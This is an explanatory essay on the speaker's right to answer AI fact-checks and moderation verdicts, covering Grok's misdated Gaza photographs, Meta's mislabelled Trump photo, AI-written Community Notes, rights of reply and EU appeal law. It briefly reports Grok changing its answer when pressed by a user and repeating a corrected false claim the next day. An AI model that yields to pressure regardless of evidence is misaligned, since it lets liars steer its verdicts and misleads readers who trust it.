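# The right to answer an AI verdict: hearing the speaker in automated fact-checking and content moderation

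## What an AI verdict is and how a person can answer one

Fact-checking means testing a public claim against evidence and publishing the result. Content moderation means enforcing a platform's rules on what its users post. People used to do nearly all of this judging, but software now does much of it. For example, a chatbot answers that a photograph is ten years old, or a program attaches a warning to a post and shows the post to fewer readers. A verdict is a published judgment that a claim is true, false or misleading, or that a post breaks a rule. It is an AI verdict when software makes it, drafts it or decides which posts it covers. The speaker is the person or organisation whose claim or post the verdict concerns, and usually nobody asks the speaker anything first. A hearing is any procedure, before or after the verdict, in which somebody has to consider the speaker's answer. The dispute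 is over what hearing, if any, the speaker should get.

### The kinds of AI verdict

On X, formerly Twitter, users tag the chatbot Grok beneath a post and ask "is this true?" Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers publicly in the same thread. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, sampled 169,137 exchanges from the spring of 2025, of which 17.8% were requests to verify something, and measured a median wait of 2.68 minutes. The median answer drew 44 views. Most of these verdicts therefore reach few people, and problems arise when one spreads widely. In the summer of 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders posted pictures of a malnourished child in Gaza, and Grok told a user they were from Yemen in 2016. DW's *Fact check* (2025) found the senator's post flooded with people repeating that answer, though the Associated Press had distributed the pictures that July with metadata locating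 the family in Gaza City.

Independent fact-checkers rate posts on Meta's platforms, Facebook, Instagram and Threads, as False, Altered, Partly False, Missing Context, Satire or True. Meta's systems then label the misleading posts, rank the worst of them lower in people's feeds and look for copies. According to Meta's *How fact-checking works*, the software may also show a post to fewer people because it predicts the post is misinformation, before any fact-checker has reviewed it. Meta announced in 2025 that it would replace its fact-checking programme in the United States with notes written by users. The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026) reports that Meta is testing such notes in 16 Latin American countries as a possible replacement there too, against the advice of its oversight board.

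Those notes follow the model of X's Community Notes, in which users write short notes that add context to a post and other users rate them. A note appears under the post only if raters who usually disagree with one another find it helpful. X opened the system to automated writers in 2025, and R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* explains that human raters judge their drafts through the same process as everyone else's. Indicator found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. Almost anyone with a verified phone number and email address can run such a writer, and Columbia Journalism Review points out that X cannot see the method it uses.

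Objection, a company that launched in April 2026, charges for AI verdicts. A panel of language models rules on whether a claim in the press is true, and the company promises the claim's author a chance to respond with evidence.

### A label on the wrong photograph

On 13 July 2024 a gunman tried to kill Donald Trump at a rally in Pennsylvania. Evan Vucci of the Associated Press photographed Trump with his fist in the air and Secret Service agents around him. Somebody then altered the picture so that the agents seemed to be smiling, and the fake spread. According to PetaPixel's *Facebook Mistook a Real Trump Assassination Photo As Fake* (2024), USA Today published a fact-check of the fake on 15 July, and Meta correctly labeled the altered picture.

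Joel Kaplan, Meta's vice-president for global policy, explains what happened next in *Review of Fact-Checking Label and Meta AI Responses*. Once a picture has a label, Meta's software searches for identical or nearly identical pictures and labels those as well. The fake and the original differed only in the agents' faces, so the software treated them as the same picture and put the fake's label on the genuine photograph. The label, as quoted by Entrepreneur, said that independent fact-checkers had reviewed "a similar photo" and found it altered in a misleading way. That was accurate, but a reader would still have thought the real photograph was fake.

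Matching makes fact-checking feasible on a platform of this size, since a few people can rate one post and software can deal with the copies. It also multiplies any mistake. Instagram's *Reducing the distribution of false information* explains that a rating on any one of Meta's three platforms triggers automatic labels on identical content across all of them, and everyone who views the content, anywhere in the world, sees the label. Meta is more careful with words than with pictures. Its systems generally leave alone a post that makes a similar claim in different wording. Meta's reason is that a small change of phrasing can change whether a claim is true, but a small change to a face in a picture can do the same.

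A poster could have given a short reply: this is Vucci's original, here is the Associated Press's copy, compare the agents' expressions. Anyone could have checked this in a minute by looking at the two pictures side by side. Finding the right person to tell was harder. Instagram's 2024 instructions required anyone disputing a rating to explain why it was inaccurate, but this rating was accurate for a different picture. The fact-checkers could not necessarily help either. Lead Stories, one of Meta's fact-checking partners, warns on its *Contact* page that only Facebook can remove a label that Facebook has automatically extended to another post. In the end, users on X noticed the label, and a Meta spokeswoman conceded the error there.

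### The steps at which a speaker can answer

Notice comes first, because nobody can answer a verdict they don't know about. The platform decides whether to send it. Notice doesn't change the verdict, though it may start a time limit for answering, and it is of little use without the grounds. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) classified Grok's answers to tens of thousands of requests for verification from January and February 2026. Only 30.4% of the answers named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred to unnamed reports or searches, and the rest offered no evidence. A speaker facing one of those answers can dispute the conclusion but has no specific evidence to rebut.

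A chance to comment is an invitation to answer before publication. The fact-checker or editor decides whether to offer it and how to weigh the response. A response can change the most at this stage, including whether there is a verdict at all. Meta's account of how its partners work allows this step but does not require it, saying that a review "may include calling sources". A chatbot that answers within three minutes gives the speaker no chance to comment first, and neither does a matching program. The closest automated equivalent is X's collaborative note, which an AI drafts and people then help revise. But Roboin's *X begins testing Collaborative Notes* (2026) explains that contributors need a minimum score to propose a change, which they earn by writing notes others find helpful. Having written the post in question does not entitle someone to propose changes.

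With a right of reply, the verdict stays up and the speaker's answer appears alongside it, in a space controlled by whoever published the verdict. On a social platform the speaker can also reply in the thread, but this is weaker because the label stays fixed to the post while the reply may be lost among hundreds of others. Community Notes contributors may write notes saying that a post is *not* misleading, and they wrote 2,981 such notes on the posts in Wack and Warren's sample. X's rules keep all of these notes from appearing under the post, so other raters can read the defence but the public can't.

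Some people argue with the chatbot instead. After the shooting at Bondi Beach in Sydney, Grok misidentified genuine footage of the attack and changed its answer only when a user pressed it, according to The Standard's *Grok spews misinformation about deadly Australia shooting*. Such corrections may not last. *Grok, is that Gaza?*, by Agence France-Presse journalists Orsini and Mahieddine, describes a photo of a nine-year-old girl taken in Gaza in August 2025, which Grok said was from Yemen in 2018. When challenged, Grok eventually produced an answer admitting the mistake, but the next day it gave new questioners the Yemen story again, which is a good reason not to count arguing with a chatbot as a hearing.

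An appeal is a request to review a verdict and change it if it is wrong. Under Instagram's 2024 procedure, a poster could appeal each rating once, within seven days of the notification, with a link to a supporting source. The fact-checker or Meta decided the appeal. Fact-checkers aimed to respond within three business days, and Meta automatically rejected any request still waiting after 14. If several organisations had rated the post, all of them had to change their ratings before the restrictions were lifted. Lead Stories accepts appeals only from the original creator or publisher, so someone who only reshared a post cannot appeal. Appeals can succeed. A journalist at Reason wrote to both Facebook and Science Feedback about a "false information" label on an article, and Science Feedback apologised and removed it. Facebook replied that its partners, not Facebook, were responsible for appeals.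 The procedure for Community Notes is more limited. According to their help pages, both X and Meta let the author of a post request "additional review" of a note.

The speaker may concede, fix the post and say so openly, or the fact-checker may find that its own article was wrong and publish a correction. In both cases the fact-checker or Meta decides whether the change is enough. If it is, the label comes off, the post regains its reach and the strike against the account is removed. Instagram warned that deleting the post instead makes a review impossible and leaves the strike in place.

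### When a verdict on a claim becomes a verdict on a person

A finding such as "this picture is altered" is about one picture, but platforms count it as a strike against the account that posted it, and after a certain number of strikes they act against the account itself. Meta's *Penalties for sharing fact-checked content* explains what happens outside the United States to people who repeatedly post material rated false or altered. For 90 days, Meta shows all of that person's posts to fewer people, including posts nobody has questioned. Pages, groups and websites lose the ability to earn money and to advertise, and would-be followers may see a warning. Meta can apply these penalties without anyone having judged the person, because they depend on the number of strikes, and a wrong verdict that goes unchallenged still counts. The Trump fake was rated "altered", and Kaplan did not say whether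 anyone received a strike for posting the original.

On X, a Community Note can reduce the income of the person whose post it corrects. Musk announced in October 2023 that a corrected post would no longer earn its author a share of revenue (Fortune, 2023). A March 2026 rule on undisclosed AI-generated video of armed conflict extends the penalty beyond the single post. Offenders lose revenue sharing for 90 days, and permanently if they do it again, according to X's announcement, quoted by 404 Media. A Community Note is one of the triggers. Because AI now drafts notes, a machine's draft can start a process that ends someone's income from the platform.

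An AI verdict on a claim can damage a person's reputation even when no rule attaches a penalty to it. After Grok's answer about the girl in Gaza, people accused Aymeric Caron, the French lawmaker who had posted her picture, of spreading disinformation. Orsini and Mahieddine also report that a similar error by Grok led users to accuse the newspaper *Libération* of manipulation. Objection builds the link between a claim and a person into its product. beSpacific's *Peter Thiel-Backed Tribunal Is Putting Journalists on Trial* includes a reporter's account of learning that a ruling on one old article would change his personal "Honor Index" score.

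### Accuracy, legitimacy and the two errors

A verdict is accurate if it matches the facts, while a decision-maker is legitimate if people accept its decisions as rightly made, even when they lose. A fact-checker can be right every time and still lack legitimacy with people who never got to answer. A court that most people respect can also convict the wrong man. Kaplan was dealing with both an inaccurate verdict and doubts about legitimacy when he insisted that bias had not caused the error over the photograph but said he understood why people might think it had. Meta could correct the label quickly, but the suspicion of bias was harder to remove.

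An inaccurate verdict either condemns a true claim or clears a false one. Wack and Warren call the corresponding errors by readers incorrect rejection (doubting something accurate) and incorrect acceptance (believing something inaccurate), and they argue that fact-checking has concentrated almost entirely on incorrect acceptance. In their data, Grok gave a plain true-or-false verdict on 19,042 doubted posts, and the verdict was "true" for 51.4% of them. Even if Grok made a fair number of mistakes, many of the people whose posts were doubted had said something accurate.

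Speakers have good reason to object when an AI labels their true claim "false", and they often have the evidence, but they have no reason to object when it labels their false claim "true". Hearing speakers should therefore catch the first kind of error far better than the second, and a system that hears only speakers may become more lenient over time.

### What a wrong verdict does to readers

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) ran an early experiment on the harm AI fact-checks can do, reported in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*. They showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants saw only the headlines, others also saw fact-checks by people, and others saw, or could choose to see, fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5. The model called 18 of the 20 false headlines false, but only 3 of the 20 true ones true.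 It called 4 of the true ones false and was unsure about the other 13. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a later reanalysis, counts the unsure answers as errors and puts the model's accuracy at 52%, about the same as guessing.

In the study, discernment was the share of true headlines a person believed minus the share of false ones. Human fact-checks raised it by about 18 percentage points, while ChatGPT's produced no significant change. When ChatGPT had called a true headline false, belief in that headline was 12.75 points lower among people who had to view its answer than among people who saw no fact-check. That figure comes from four headlines and a long-outdated model, so it is not a guide to present systems.

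Newer chatbots do much better. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) reports an experiment in which 705 Americans rated their trust in headlines on a five-point scale, questioned a chatbot about them and rated them again. The chatbots ran on GPT 5.1 with live web search, and the researchers gave them either a left-wing or a right-wing slant, which made little difference. The chatbots correctly labelled 80% to 91% of true headlines and 85% to 91% of false ones. Wrong verdicts were rarer, but they still did harm. Trust in a true headline rose by about one point when a chatbot correctly called it true, and fell by about one point when a chatbot wrongly called it false.

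According to He and colleagues, the improvement came from building their chatbots for fact-checking and telling them to consult sites such as Snopes where possible. The earlier study used a general-purpose ChatGPT. It may also have helped that the false headlines came from fact-checking sites, so published answers were available. A claim that nobody has yet examined is a harder test, and the speaker may be the only one with the evidence.

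### Four views of what the speaker is owed

Some people think whoever issues a verdict should ask the speaker first, because an answer can then prevent a mistake rather than only help correct it later. Others accept that the verdict may come first, because falsehoods spread quickly, as long as the speaker then has an appeal that can change the result. Supporters of the Community Notes model would let neither the speaker nor the machine decide, and would publish a verdict only when raters who usually disagree with each other endorse it. Still others think nobody owes the speaker a hearing. That position fits the argument in R Street Institute's *Fact Checking in the Age of AI* that an AI's output is protected speech and that competition between tools, rather than regulation, should correct its errors.

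## The view that the speaker should be heard before publication

In December 2024 the American investigative newsroom ProPublica was preparing a story about Pete Hegseth, Donald Trump's choice for defence secretary. Hegseth had said that the West Point military academy had once offered him a place. As ProPublica's editor Jesse Eisinger later explained on X, the academy's press office twice told the newsroom that Hegseth had never applied. A reporter put this to Hegseth, who produced his acceptance letter. West Point admitted its mistake and ProPublica dropped the story.

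The newsroom had already asked the institution that held the records and then checked with it again, so more research of the usual kind would probably not have helped, but Hegseth had the letter. The case for hearing speakers first rests mainly on situations like this one, where the speaker has evidence that nobody else has.

AI fact-checkers are more exposed to the problem than reporters are, because they work from what is already in writing. Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025), in *Show Me the Work*, divide automated fact-checking into four steps: picking out a claim, retrieving evidence, predicting whether the claim is true and generating an explanation. None of these involves asking anyone. The evidence tends to come from news articles, Wikipedia or web searches, and ordinary search engines look for pages relevant to a claim, which may not settle it. Chatbots search much better than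 they did a few years ago, but no search engine can find a private letter that was never put online.

Speakers also know what they meant. A post that looks like a false statement may be a joke or a quotation, or may refer to a different year from the one the fact-checker assumed. Asking the speaker can clear that up before the fact-checker refutes a claim the speaker never meant to make. A speaker who has made a false claim may pretend to have meant something milder, but the fact-checker can deal with that by reporting the explanation and still judging the words that readers saw.

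Editors treat hearing the speaker before publication as a practical matter as well as a moral one. Channel 4, the British broadcaster, tells its producers that fairness and accuracy "go hand-in-hand", because inaccurate content will probably also be unfair to someone.

### "Hear the other side"

Lawyers know the principle as *audi alteram partem*, Latin for "hear the other side". In Seneca's play *Medea*, from the first century, Medea tells King Creon that someone who decides a case without hearing both sides has acted unjustly, even if the decision was right. English judges later enforced the same principle. In 1723 the Court of King's Bench ordered the University of Cambridge to restore the degrees it had taken from the scholar Richard Bentley without first summoning him. One judge remarked that even God let Adam defend himself before sentencing him.

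Medea's complaint is that a verdict reached without hearing her is illegitimate, even if it is accurate. An editor who accepts the maxim must therefore call the speaker before publishing even when the evidence is overwhelming, while an editor who cares only about accuracy could skip the call in that case.

A fair objection to applying a courtroom rule to journalism is that the rule developed for bodies that can take something away, as Cambridge took Bentley's degrees, whereas a newspaper only publishes its findings. Courts have been wary of turning the editor's duty into law, and in *Mosley v. United Kingdom* the European Court of Human Rights declined to make newspapers warn people before exposing their private lives. The objection is weaker for many AI verdicts. A label that cuts a post's reach, adds a strike to the account and may end its owner's advertising income is a penalty, which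 puts the platform in much the same position as Cambridge. A chatbot's answer to a single user is more like journalism, at least until it spreads.

### The editor's duty to ask

British journalists often use "right of reply" to mean a chance to comment before publication, as do the BBC's 2019 editorial guidelines. In European law, it means a right to have one's answer published afterwards. A newspaper can meet either obligation without meeting the other. It might call the speaker, weigh the answer and print one line of it, or run the speaker's full reply the following week without having called beforehand.

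British broadcasters must follow a code written by Ofcom, the communications regulator. Under Ofcom's *Section Seven* (2017), a programme that alleges wrongdoing or incompetence, or makes another significant allegation, should normally give the people concerned "an appropriate and timely opportunity to respond". If they refuse to appear, the programme should say so, and should give their explanation where leaving it out would be unfair. A broadcaster that skips these steps breaks the code only if the programme treats someone unfairly as a result. Under the BBC's 2019 guidelines, which are more specific about procedure, journalists should describe the allegations in enough detail for an informed answer, set a fair deadline, and record whom they approached and when.

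Ofcom's draft *BBC Online Material Code* (2026), published for consultation in July, extends these fairness rules to the BBC's websites, apps and social media accounts, including reposts, as far as Ofcom considers the rules relevant. It defines online material without regard to who or what wrote it, so an AI verdict on a BBC page would presumably carry the same duty as a reporter's article. An identical verdict from Grok would carry none, because the duty depends on the publisher.

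Fact-checkers have their own code, the International Fact-Checking Network's *The commitments of the Code of Principles*. Organisations that want the network's approval must show an assessor that they comply with it. Each one "seeks where possible to contact those who made the claim" and asks them for supporting evidence. The code then limits this duty in four ways:

- Contact is often impossible when the claim appeared online.
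- A speaker's failure to answer in good time should not hold up the fact-check.
- If the speaker adds caveats, the fact-checker may still check the original claim.
- Fact-checkers may decide not to make contact, for safety or other legitimate reasons.

Ofcom's rule exists to protect the person, while the fact-checkers' rule comes under methodology and exists to gather evidence. These purposes could lead an AI fact-checker to act differently when it has already found conclusive proof in public records. It would have no reason to ask the speaker if the purpose is to gather evidence, but it should still ask if the purpose is fairness, at least when the verdict accuses somebody of something.

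The fact-checkers' code also gives little help to a speaker whom nobody contacted. According to the International Fact-Checking Network's *Complaints Policy*, the network is not an appeals body and leaves specific complaints to the organisation concerned and any press regulator it belongs to. The network can suspend or expel an organisation that seriously violates the code, but that doesn't change the verdict.

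### The legal right to a published answer

In 1974 the Council of Europe, the intergovernmental body behind the European Convention on Human Rights, adopted a resolution on replies in the press. Thirty years later it revised the principles for digital media, as McGonagle explains. Its *Recommendation Rec(2004)16* (2004) asks governments to give people and organisations a right of reply, or an equivalent remedy, when the media present inaccurate facts about them that affect their rights. Claimants should request a reply within "a reasonably short time". The medium may refuse a reply that is longer than the correction requires. Otherwise it should publish the reply free of charge and, as far as possible, with the same prominence as the original. The recommendation does not cover opinions and does not bind governments.

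The European Union's *Audiovisual Media Services Directive* (2010) has a binding rule for television. Article 28 gives people and organisations a right of reply if a programme damages their legitimate interests, especially their reputation, by asserting incorrect facts. It sets no fixed deadline or maximum length. Member states decide the procedure, but they must allow enough time for people living in other member states to use it.

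French law is more exact. Under a 2004 law on the digital economy, anyone named or identifiable in an online publication may demand a reply. According to Droit-Technologie (2016), the person has three months from publication to ask, and the publisher then has three days to insert the reply. If the site is anonymous, the request goes to the company hosting it. The implementing decree, the Journal officiel de la République française's *Décret no 2007-1527 du 24 octobre 2007 relatif au droit de réponse* (2007), requires a written reply no longer than the message it answers, and never more than 200 lines. The reply must stay up as long as the original does. A claimant can also offer to withdraw the demand if the publisher corrects or deletes the passage within three days, which gives the publisher a good reason to reconsider it. Others cannot simply claim on the speaker's behalf, because the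 right is "strictly personal", according to the Cour d'appel de Montpellier's *Droit de réponse* (2018), a summary of a 2012 ruling.

German law protects the reply from an immediate rebuttal. Under Gesetze Bayern's *§ 20 Gegendarstellung*, both the reply and any response to it must keep to facts, and the publisher may not link the response directly to the reply.

AI verdicts fit these laws badly. The Council of Europe and the EU protect people against false statements about themselves, and a verdict on a claim might not mention the speaker. Aymeric Caron, the French lawmaker who posted the picture of the girl in Gaza, suffered the kind of harm these laws are meant to remedy. But Grok's false statement was about the photograph, and it isn't clear that its answer contained anything inaccurate about him. French law might help more, since it requires only that the publication name or identify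 the person.

The laws also assume a fixed text to put the reply beside, but a chatbot writes a new answer for each person who asks. Giving Caron's reply equal prominence would mean storing it and attaching it to every later answer about that photograph.

France poses a further obstacle, because its decree excludes services whose users can respond directly to a message about them. The members of parliament Belluco, Taché and colleagues (2023) complained in *Amendement no 261* that this makes the right mostly unusable on the main social networks, where anyone can reply. They proposed removing the exclusion but never formally moved their amendment. Blocman (2008), in *Right of Reply Online Operational*, describes an early case in which a Paris judge read the exclusion narrowly. Two insurance companies wanted to answer articles on a consumer association's website, and the association pointed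 out that they could post in its discussion forum. The judge held that a forum message was no substitute for a reply to the editorial part of the site, but the companies still lost because they had not identified the passages they disputed. By the same reasoning, a comment in the thread would be a poor substitute for a reply attached to a platform's label, though the ruling concerned an ordinary website.

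Some critics oppose any compulsory reply. EDRi, a European digital rights group, published a warning that a human rights organisation might have to give space on its website to a military dictatorship's spokesperson. The United Kingdom and Slovakia reserved the right not to follow the 2004 recommendation for online services, and in *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* the US Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that gave political candidates a right of reply in newspapers. Giving the speaker a chance to comment before publication avoids this problem because the publisher still decides what to print.

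### A request for comment, step by step

Grok's mistake about Senator Bernie Sanders's photographs from Gaza is a useful test of this view, because we can consider what would have happened if a system had tried to ask the senator before it answered.

The request has to identify the claim and what seems to be wrong with it, for example, "You posted these pictures as showing Gaza, and we intend to say that they show Yemen in 2016." A senator has a press office that reads such messages, but most people on X don't. X itself could notify any account, even an anonymous one. A chatbot run by another company might have no private channel, and asking in public would spread the accusation before anybody had checked it. Copied material is harder still, because if a thousand accounts repost a picture, most of their owners won't know where it came from, and a screenshot may not show whose post it was.

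French law requires claimants to prove their identity, which makes sense for a personal right. Identity matters less when someone is submitting evidence. A link to the Associated Press original would have been as useful from a stranger as from the senator, so a system that couldn't find the speaker could still invite evidence from anyone.

Ofcom's *Guidance notes on Section Seven* (2021) call for giving the person enough information about the arguments and evidence to "respond properly". Here that would mean sending the senator's office a link to the 2016 page where the pictures had supposedly appeared. Many AI answers would fail at this step, as would most of those in Wack and Warren's sample.

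The fact-checkers whom Warren and colleagues interviewed wanted much the same from automated tools as a speaker would: explanations that trace the reasoning, cite specific evidence, and identify uncertainty and gaps. Writing such an explanation could prevent some errors before the speaker sees it. Grok would have needed a page from 2016 showing the same pictures to support its accusation against Sanders, and no such page could have existed because the pictures were new.

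Ofcom's code does not specify how many hours a person should have to respond. A reporter might allow a day for a simple question, and longer for an investigation built on hundreds of documents. A chatbot's user expects an answer almost at once, and the senator might be asleep. The system could say that it had not verified the pictures and had asked the person who posted them. That reply would disappoint the user, and it would need careful wording, since "possibly from Yemen" would do much of the damage of a full verdict. Delay is easier when no user is waiting. For example, a platform could ask an account holder for a response before adding a strike to the account.

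Under Ofcom's guidance, a broadcaster doesn't have to use a speaker's whole response but should fairly represent its substance. If the speaker withdraws a statement, the broadcaster may still have to reflect the material facts of their position. Language models are good at summarising an answer, but deciding whether it should change the verdict is harder. A reporter can ring the Associated Press to check what the senator's office said, while a model may have only the senator's word and whatever it can find online. A model may also give way too easily. Grok corrected itself about the Bondi Beach footage when a user pressed it, but a model that yields to pressure will also accept false claims from liars. Experiments would have to test whether replies make AI judges more accurate overall. Any correction must also last, so the system has to keep the speaker's evidence and use it when the next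 person asks about the same pictures.

### Speakers who attack the reporter or stay silent

Besides answering ProPublica, Hegseth posted his acceptance letter on X before the newsroom had published anything and accused it of planning a knowingly false report. MacMillan (2025), in *The right of (no) reply*, cites the public attacks on ProPublica as an example of a wider change, in which people increasingly meet requests for comment with hostility, defamation or silence. A request also warns the speaker, who can use the time to publish a friendlier version first or to turn supporters against a named reporter. Journalists who have been through this may wonder why they should keep asking.

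The Hegseth case is also a good answer to these complaints. His attack on ProPublica included the letter, which kept it from publishing a false story about the man who would soon run the Pentagon. Avoiding that error was worth a day of criticism on social media. An editor can ignore the insults and still use the evidence. Despite the complaints, MacMillan urges reporters to approach these exchanges with caution and does not tell them to stop asking.

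A speaker's silence is easier to deal with, because the publisher must ask for a response but need not obtain one. Under Ofcom's guidance, anyone may refuse to take part, and a refusal need not normally stop the programme. The same applies under the fact-checkers' code when a speaker does not reply in time.

Automation changes the balance somewhat. Abuse aimed at software hurts less than abuse aimed at a reporter, although the people who run the software may still receive it. But fewer speakers will probably reply, since people who ignore a journalist's call will ignore an automated message even more readily, and some will take it for a scam. A system that sends messages to thousands of neglected inboxes and then reports that each owner "declined to comment" would add a new accusation, because readers tend to take those words as a sign of guilt. It should say whether the speaker refused,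 did not reply or could not be reached, and how long the speaker had to answer.

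## The view that a verdict may come first if an appeal follows

Asking every speaker before publishing a verdict means writing to many people who know their post was false, and to many more who don't mind a label. A platform that decides first and reviews on request hears only from people who object, so its human reviewers can spend their time on those cases. Deciding first also lets the platform label a false post about a polling station's closing time while the polls are still open. If the label is wrong, the platform can remove it.

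An appeal after the verdict is enough only if the review is a real one. In "Technological Due Process" (2008), the American law professor Danielle Citron described what that requires when government software cuts off benefits or stops people boarding planes. In Colorado, programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system, which then applied them to everyone. Citron argued that such software makes policy and decides individual cases at the same time, without the safeguards for either. The public never comments on the code, and the people it affects can't find out which rule went against them. She wanted every system to keep an audit trail of the facts and rules behind each decision. She also wanted hearing officers to learn about automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's answer, and to explain in detail why they had relied on a computer's decision.

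Citron was writing about governments, which American constitutional law binds in a way that it doesn't bind X or Meta. She also didn't argue that the hearing should always come second. American courts decide when it should happen by weighing the interests at stake under *Mathews v. Eldridge*. But her condition also applies to platforms, where a quick automated decision is tolerable only if somebody can later see its basis and challenge it. Shin's *Legible Machines, Contestable Truths* similarly argues that people need to be able to rebut the evidence behind an AI fact-check and get the verdict revised, not just read an explanation.

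European law largely follows this approach. Virkkunen (2026), the European Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, told the European Parliament that clear explanations and robust appeals had already led platforms to reinstate millions of pieces of content. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission reported on implementation of user speech rights* (2026), platforms reversed their decisions in 30% of 165 million internal appeals over two years.

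### The route through the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the European Union's main law on online platforms. In the text that the Council of the EU (2022) published, the route begins with Article 17. A platform that restricts a post must give the poster a "clear and specific statement of reasons" no later than the day the restriction starts. The statement has to cover:

- what the platform did, and for how long
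- the facts and circumstances it relied on
- whether software found the post or took part in the decision
- which law or rule the post breaks, and why
- how to challenge the decision

The platform has no duty under this article if it has no electronic contact details for the poster. GFF, a German civil rights group, argued in a complaint about TikTok that standardised replies do not satisfy the article, because they do not give people enough information to decide whether to change their behaviour or fight the restriction.

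Under Article 20, the poster then has at least six months to complain to the platform, electronically and free of charge. The complaint needs no legal argument, though a platform must temporarily stop processing complaints from people who keep sending plainly unfounded ones. If the complaint contains sufficient grounds, the platform must reverse its decision "without undue delay". Software may make the first decision alone, but qualified staff must supervise the decision on the complaint, which cannot rest solely on automated means. The word "solely" leaves room for an AI to draft every answer and an employee to approve hundreds a day. This ban is hard to enforce from outside the company. In *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)*, a written question to the Commission, Arimont (2026), a member of the European Parliament, asked how it enforces the ban.

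Where Article 20 applies, Instagram's 2024 procedure for disputing a fact-check, with its seven-day window and automatic rejection of requests that had waited too long, would not meet these terms. Meta also could not send the poster to the fact-checker, as Facebook did with Reason, because the platform itself must decide the complaint. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Facebook's and Instagram's appeal systems did not let users add explanations or supporting evidence. Such an appeal is hardly a hearing, because the speaker can't answer the verdict beyond objecting to it. Companies that fall short risk fines of up to 6% of global revenue, according to the law firm RPC's note on the findings, *Commission presses platforms on appeals notice and action and transparency under DSA* (2026).

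Article 21 also lets the poster take the dispute to any independent body that a national regulator has certified. The poster doesn't have to complain to the platform first, and pays little or nothing. The body has 90 days to decide, or 180 in very complex cases. Both sides must take part in good faith, but the decision doesn't bind either of them, and the poster can still go to court.

The value of an appeal to these bodies depends on the platform. Eder, Russo and colleagues review the bodies' first reports in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*. All of them work either for User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, or for a company that sells moderation software, so they have an interest in the system's success, but the figures they give are unflattering. Platforms handled content as User Rights recommended in 64.9% of cases, but the figure was close to 90% for TikTok and about 13% for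 Meta. In 66% of the decisions for which a platform should have supplied the restricted content, User Rights had to rule without all the information it needed, and it nearly always found for the user by default. A speaker who wins by default gets no finding on whether the post was accurate.

The early part of the procedure may be more useful to someone with good evidence. The dispute body first passes the user's explanation to the platform, which can reverse its decision immediately. Eder and colleagues report that 35.8% of User Rights' completed cases ended this way, compared with 10% at another body. It seems that some platforms will correct a decision once an outside body makes them read the user's answer.

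### Which AI verdicts open the route

Articles 17 and 20 apply only if the platform restricted the post's visibility, the poster's payments, the service or the account because it considered the post illegal or contrary to its terms.

Demotion is the easiest case, since Article 17 names it. Article 14 requires platforms to set out in their terms any restrictions they place on what users post, so a policy of demoting false posts belongs in the terms, and applying that policy looks like enforcing them. This weakens the objection a platform might raise, that false posts break none of its rules and it merely shows them to fewer people. It is harder to say what a demotion is, because every feed ranks some posts below others. Leerssen (2023), in *An end to shadow banning?*, suggests looking for a later adjustment to the score that a ranking system gives a post for its expected engagement. On this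 test, Meta demotes a post when it cuts the post's reach because software predicts misinformation, but not when the post sinks because nobody clicks on it. The poster will struggle to tell from falling views which of these happened, so in practice they can appeal only if the platform discloses the demotion.

A fact-check label leaves the post in place, and neither article mentions labels. But the European Commission's *API and Schema*, which sets out the form platforms use to file their statements of reasons in a public database, lists "Labelled content" as a restriction of visibility and includes a keyword for misinformation. Leerssen also counts disclaimers and warning screens among the measures that affect visibility. The form cannot change the statute, though, and a court might well treat a screen that covers a picture differently from a line of text beneath it. The form also requires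 the platform to state which law or term the post breaks, so a platform that adds a label "for context", without alleging any breach, could argue that it owes no reasons. Meta also ranks posts with the worst ratings lower, and the people who posted them can appeal on the basis of that demotion even if the label alone would not entitle them to.

The DSA probably gives an author no right to complain about a Community Note itself, because the note comes from users and leaves the post in place. But both articles cover restrictions on payments. If X withholds an author's advertising revenue because a note appeared, the author has a good argument for a right to a statement of reasons and to a complaint that a person must help decide. X could then restore the money and leave the note in place.

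A chatbot's verdict does not give the speaker a right to complain. When Grok wrongly tells a user that a photograph is old, the photograph stays up, and its author's income and account are unaffected. With ChatGPT, the speaker may not be a user of the service at all. Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a ‘Very Large Online Platform’* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the Commission was considering whether to put ChatGPT under the DSA's strictest rules. That would not by itself let speakers challenge a verdict, because the right to complain would still depend on the company having restricted something they posted.

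Speakers have one indirect route to an appeal. Anybody can notify a platform of content they consider illegal, and if the platform refuses to act, they can complain and go to a dispute body. A speaker whom Grok defames on X could try this. But a statement is not illegal just because it is false, and a mistaken claim such as "this picture shows Yemen in 2018" is normally lawful.

Even where a complaint is possible, success only lifts the restriction, restoring the post's reach or the author's income. It does not oblige a fact-checker to correct the article behind the label. Only the account holder can complain, so a photographer whose picture other people shared cannot contest the labels on those people's posts.

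### What data protection law adds

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to chatbot companies as well as platforms, whether or not content has been restricted. Article 16 gives people the right to have their personal data corrected if it is inaccurate and completed if it is incomplete. The right covers only information relating to an identifiable person. If a system stores the statement that Aymeric Caron spreads disinformation, he can demand a correction. But if it stores only the statement that a photograph shows Yemen, he would have to argue that this relates to him because he posted the picture. National exemptions for journalism narrow the right further.

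Article 22 comes closer to a hearing. It guarantees the right to obtain human intervention, to express one's point of view and to contest the decision, as Huang and Grote (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*. But it covers only decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. One label on a holiday picture would not qualify, but a decision that deprives a professional creator of income might. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, note that the EU Court of Justice read "decision" broadly in a 2023 ruling on credit scores. The court treated a score as a decision in its own right where a lender relies heavily on it. By analogy, an AI rating that a platform always follows might also count as a decision, although the ruling concerned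 loans.

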